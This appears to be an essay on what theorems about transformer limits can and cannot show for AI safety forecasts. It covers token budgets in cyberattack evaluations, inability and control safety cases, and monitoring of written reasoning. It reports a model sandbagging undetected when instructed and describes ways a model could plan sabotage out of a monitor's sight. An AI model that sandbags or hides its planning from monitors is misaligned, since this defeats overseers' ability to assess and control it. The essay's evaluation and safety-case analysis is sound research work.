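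- **Multiplying matrices.** The usual method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own formula one pass already performs at least 4n⁴·d operations.
- **Checking the product.** They argue that checking such a result generally takes as long as producing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check in the 1970s. To test whether AB = C, choose a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes only about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, this detects it at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss fewer than one error in a million.
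- **Checking a shortest route.** Comparing a route through 20 cities with every alternative means looking at about 10¹⁷ routes. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 20² × 2²⁰, or 400 million, steps. An agent that can run code could do that on a laptop.

Some verification problems are intractable at larger sizes, but this is true for every known method, so they don't reveal a weakness specific to transformers. The theorem is also hard to test, because Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task.

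Vishal Sikka later turned the argument into a forecast about agents. "There is no way they can be reliable," he said in an article reproduced in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*. The paper is more careful, acknowledging that several models working together can do more than one model can and mentioning efforts to combine models with more rigorous software. Many agents are already systems of that kind.

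### Proofs that arrived early

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made a milder prediction in a 2022 article. He expected machine learning to deliver many of the practical benefits of a proof that P = NP. But he noted that it seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and he thought AI was far from being able to fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs. In November 2026 he wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he had "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs themselves within five years.

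OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems, including a construction of non-sofic groups and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. An internal version of the Astra model found the arguments using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, then formalised them in Lean. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October that solved 372 open problems.

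A correct theorem could have led a forecaster to wrongly rule this out for 2026. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can do it for every statement. But OpenAI's system didn't need to succeed every time, and it solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

Fortnow made his own mistake by extrapolating from the systems of 2022. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still thinks P versus NP will need techniques AI won't come up with on its own.

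### What a forecast needs besides a theorem

Suppose someone proved that no transformer can carry out a certain dangerous task in a single pass on inputs of every length. We would need several more assumptions to conclude that AI won't do the task.

| Assumption | Why it may be false |
|---|---|
| The model writes no intermediate steps | A long enough chain of thought lets a transformer solve anything in P |
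| It has no tools | A model that can't reliably list 255 moves can write a program that prints 32,767 |
| Real cases are large enough for the limit to matter | A company's network has a fixed number of machines, and the limit may start to apply only at sizes nobody will meet |
| Only perfect performance counts | A method that works occasionally may do enough harm |
| The design stays the same | Some recurrent layers can track permutations, and a new way of representing position let small transformers copy long strings |

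The assumption about perfect performance is particularly dangerous. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) discusses proofs that every language model must sometimes hallucinate. These proofs construct a question that a given model gets wrong, but they don't show that anyone is likely to ask it, and the paper concludes that hallucinations can still be made negligibly rare. By the same reasoning, a proof that a model must sometimes fail at an attack doesn't show that it will fail often, and even a low success rate can be enough to do harm. If a method of breaking into computers works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 100 independent targets has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one.

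Shojaee and colleagues sensibly forbade tools because they wanted to study how models reason, and a program would have solved their puzzles at once. That reason doesn't apply to forecasting harm, because an attacker will use whatever tools are available.

### What the theory can forecast

The theory is better at comparisons. It implies that extra written reasoning should help most when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

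| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

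The contrast between maths and medical conversations is roughly as expected, but no one could have derived these numbers from the theory. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The models could also submit several answers, so the gains don't come only from longer reasoning.

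McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter parallel attempts that used the same total number of tokens. The parallel attempts worked best on the medical conversations and expert questions, where the model only has to answer. They were least useful when the model worked in an environment that changed as it acted. This fits the theory, because parallel attempts can't replace steps that need earlier results.

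The theory also gives the minimum number of written steps needed to solve a few exactly defined problems, at least for simplified transformers. C-RASP predicts fairly well which tasks small trained transformers will fail on when inputs get longer. If a developer adds expressive recurrent layers, the theory predicts that the model could do more sequential work without writing it down, which is a reason to repeat any tests of unwritten reasoning before relying on a monitor.

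These forecasts concern tasks such as parity and permutation tracking. Nobody seems to have shown that any dangerous task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a real network, requires solving a problem of this kind.

### How a token limit can hide an ability

Without a useful theorem, developers and governments have to test for dangerous capabilities directly. How much they can conclude from a model's failure depends on how many steps the model was allowed, and the same is true of a lower bound on the length of a chain of thought.

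AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack until it had at least 30 million tokens.

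An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have reported that no model could complete the attack. That would have been true under the test's token limit, but false for any model that could finish with 30 million tokens. An attacker could easily allow a longer run, since doing so takes no technical skill.

The same thing happens with time horizons. When AISI increased the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task one recent model completes 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

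Small token budgets can also distort the trend. From tests with 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3 months.

Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by looking at whether performance is still rising when the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues use the measure

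g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, g is about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models they examined were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even these scores probably understate what the models can do.

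Feedback can also raise a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually gets this feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. A test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback may be easier to run, but it is less like a real attack.

More tokens won't make every model dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns diminish and performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examines. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to match the original's performance. It also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. So a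 negative result can be informative if the evaluator has increased inference compute until performance levels off, which a single score can't show.

### When can a safety case argue from inability?

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use, according to a standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for a current AI system based on an inability argument, which holds that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

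*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for cyberattacks. The argument starts with a specific danger, such as a model helping someone with technical skills but no security training to break into critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for that danger, sets a threshold for each and shows that the model stays below it. Each step needs its own support. For example, the developer has to show that a model that fails the hacking exercises would also be unable to help with the attack.

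Goemans and colleagues allow mathematical proofs as evidence in a safety case. An expressivity theorem could support a claim that a model can't do some exactly defined task. But the developer would also have to show that the attack requires that task, that the model can't do it by writing out intermediate steps or using tools, and that the instances of the task are large enough for the theorem to apply. This is much harder than testing the model on exercises, so for now an inability argument has to rest on testing.

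The template also requires evidence that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. To account for the most capable attackers, they have to give the model tools, fine-tune it on similar tasks and improve the prompts until further work brings little gain. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when instructed to, so developers writing a safety case for a current model have to take the possibility seriously.

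An inability argument is most convincing when a model fails by a wide margin. GPT-4o completed 1.7 of 32 steps, which would have been reasonable evidence that it couldn't carry out such an attack alone. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, which would be much weaker evidence, especially since performance kept rising with more tokens and its best runs presumably went further.

Even a good argument of this kind goes out of date, because tokens get cheaper and people build better tools around models already in use. A developer that serves a model through its own systems can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but one that releases the weights can't take them back, so it has to allow for improvements other people will make later.

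### "It cannot plan this without writing it down"

A developer could make a narrower claim, that a model can't plan some harmful action without writing down part of its reasoning. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, this changes the safety case from an inability argument, which has to hold without any safeguards, to a control argument, which may rely on them. The safeguard here is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

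The narrower claim, that a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning, has a sounder basis in theory. Giving a model 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million may let it complete a much harder attack, but in a standard transformer the extra sequential work still has to pass through text. The narrower claim can therefore remain true despite large improvements in written reasoning that would disprove a claim that models can't do the task at all. The gap between what models can do with and without writing is currently wide. Without writing anything, the best measured models solve maths problems that take people a few minutes, while with tools and enough tokens they complete cyber tasks that take experts many hours.

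However, the developer still has to test how much planning the model can do without writing. A serious test would use tasks that resemble planning sabotage, fine-tune the model to answer them immediately, and include filler tokens and repeated questions, since both can improve the model's answers. It would then compare the results with what the model can do when it reasons in writing. If the model did badly only because it was sandbagging or unused to answering immediately, the test would understate the danger, just as a small token budget does.

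The claim also covers fewer situations. It does not help against a criminal who runs a model privately, because the only person reading the model's reasoning is the one misusing it. It does not cover harmful actions that need little reasoning, or models that reason in hidden states.

For a company that monitors its own AI agents, though, it is probably the better claim to make, provided the company also shows that its monitor understands and acts on what it reads. The failure rate the company can tolerate depends on how often the model gets a chance to cause harm. If, in 2% of cases, a model could plan a particular kind of sabotage without writing the plan down, and it had 1,000 independent opportunities, we should expect about 20 plans that the monitor could not read.
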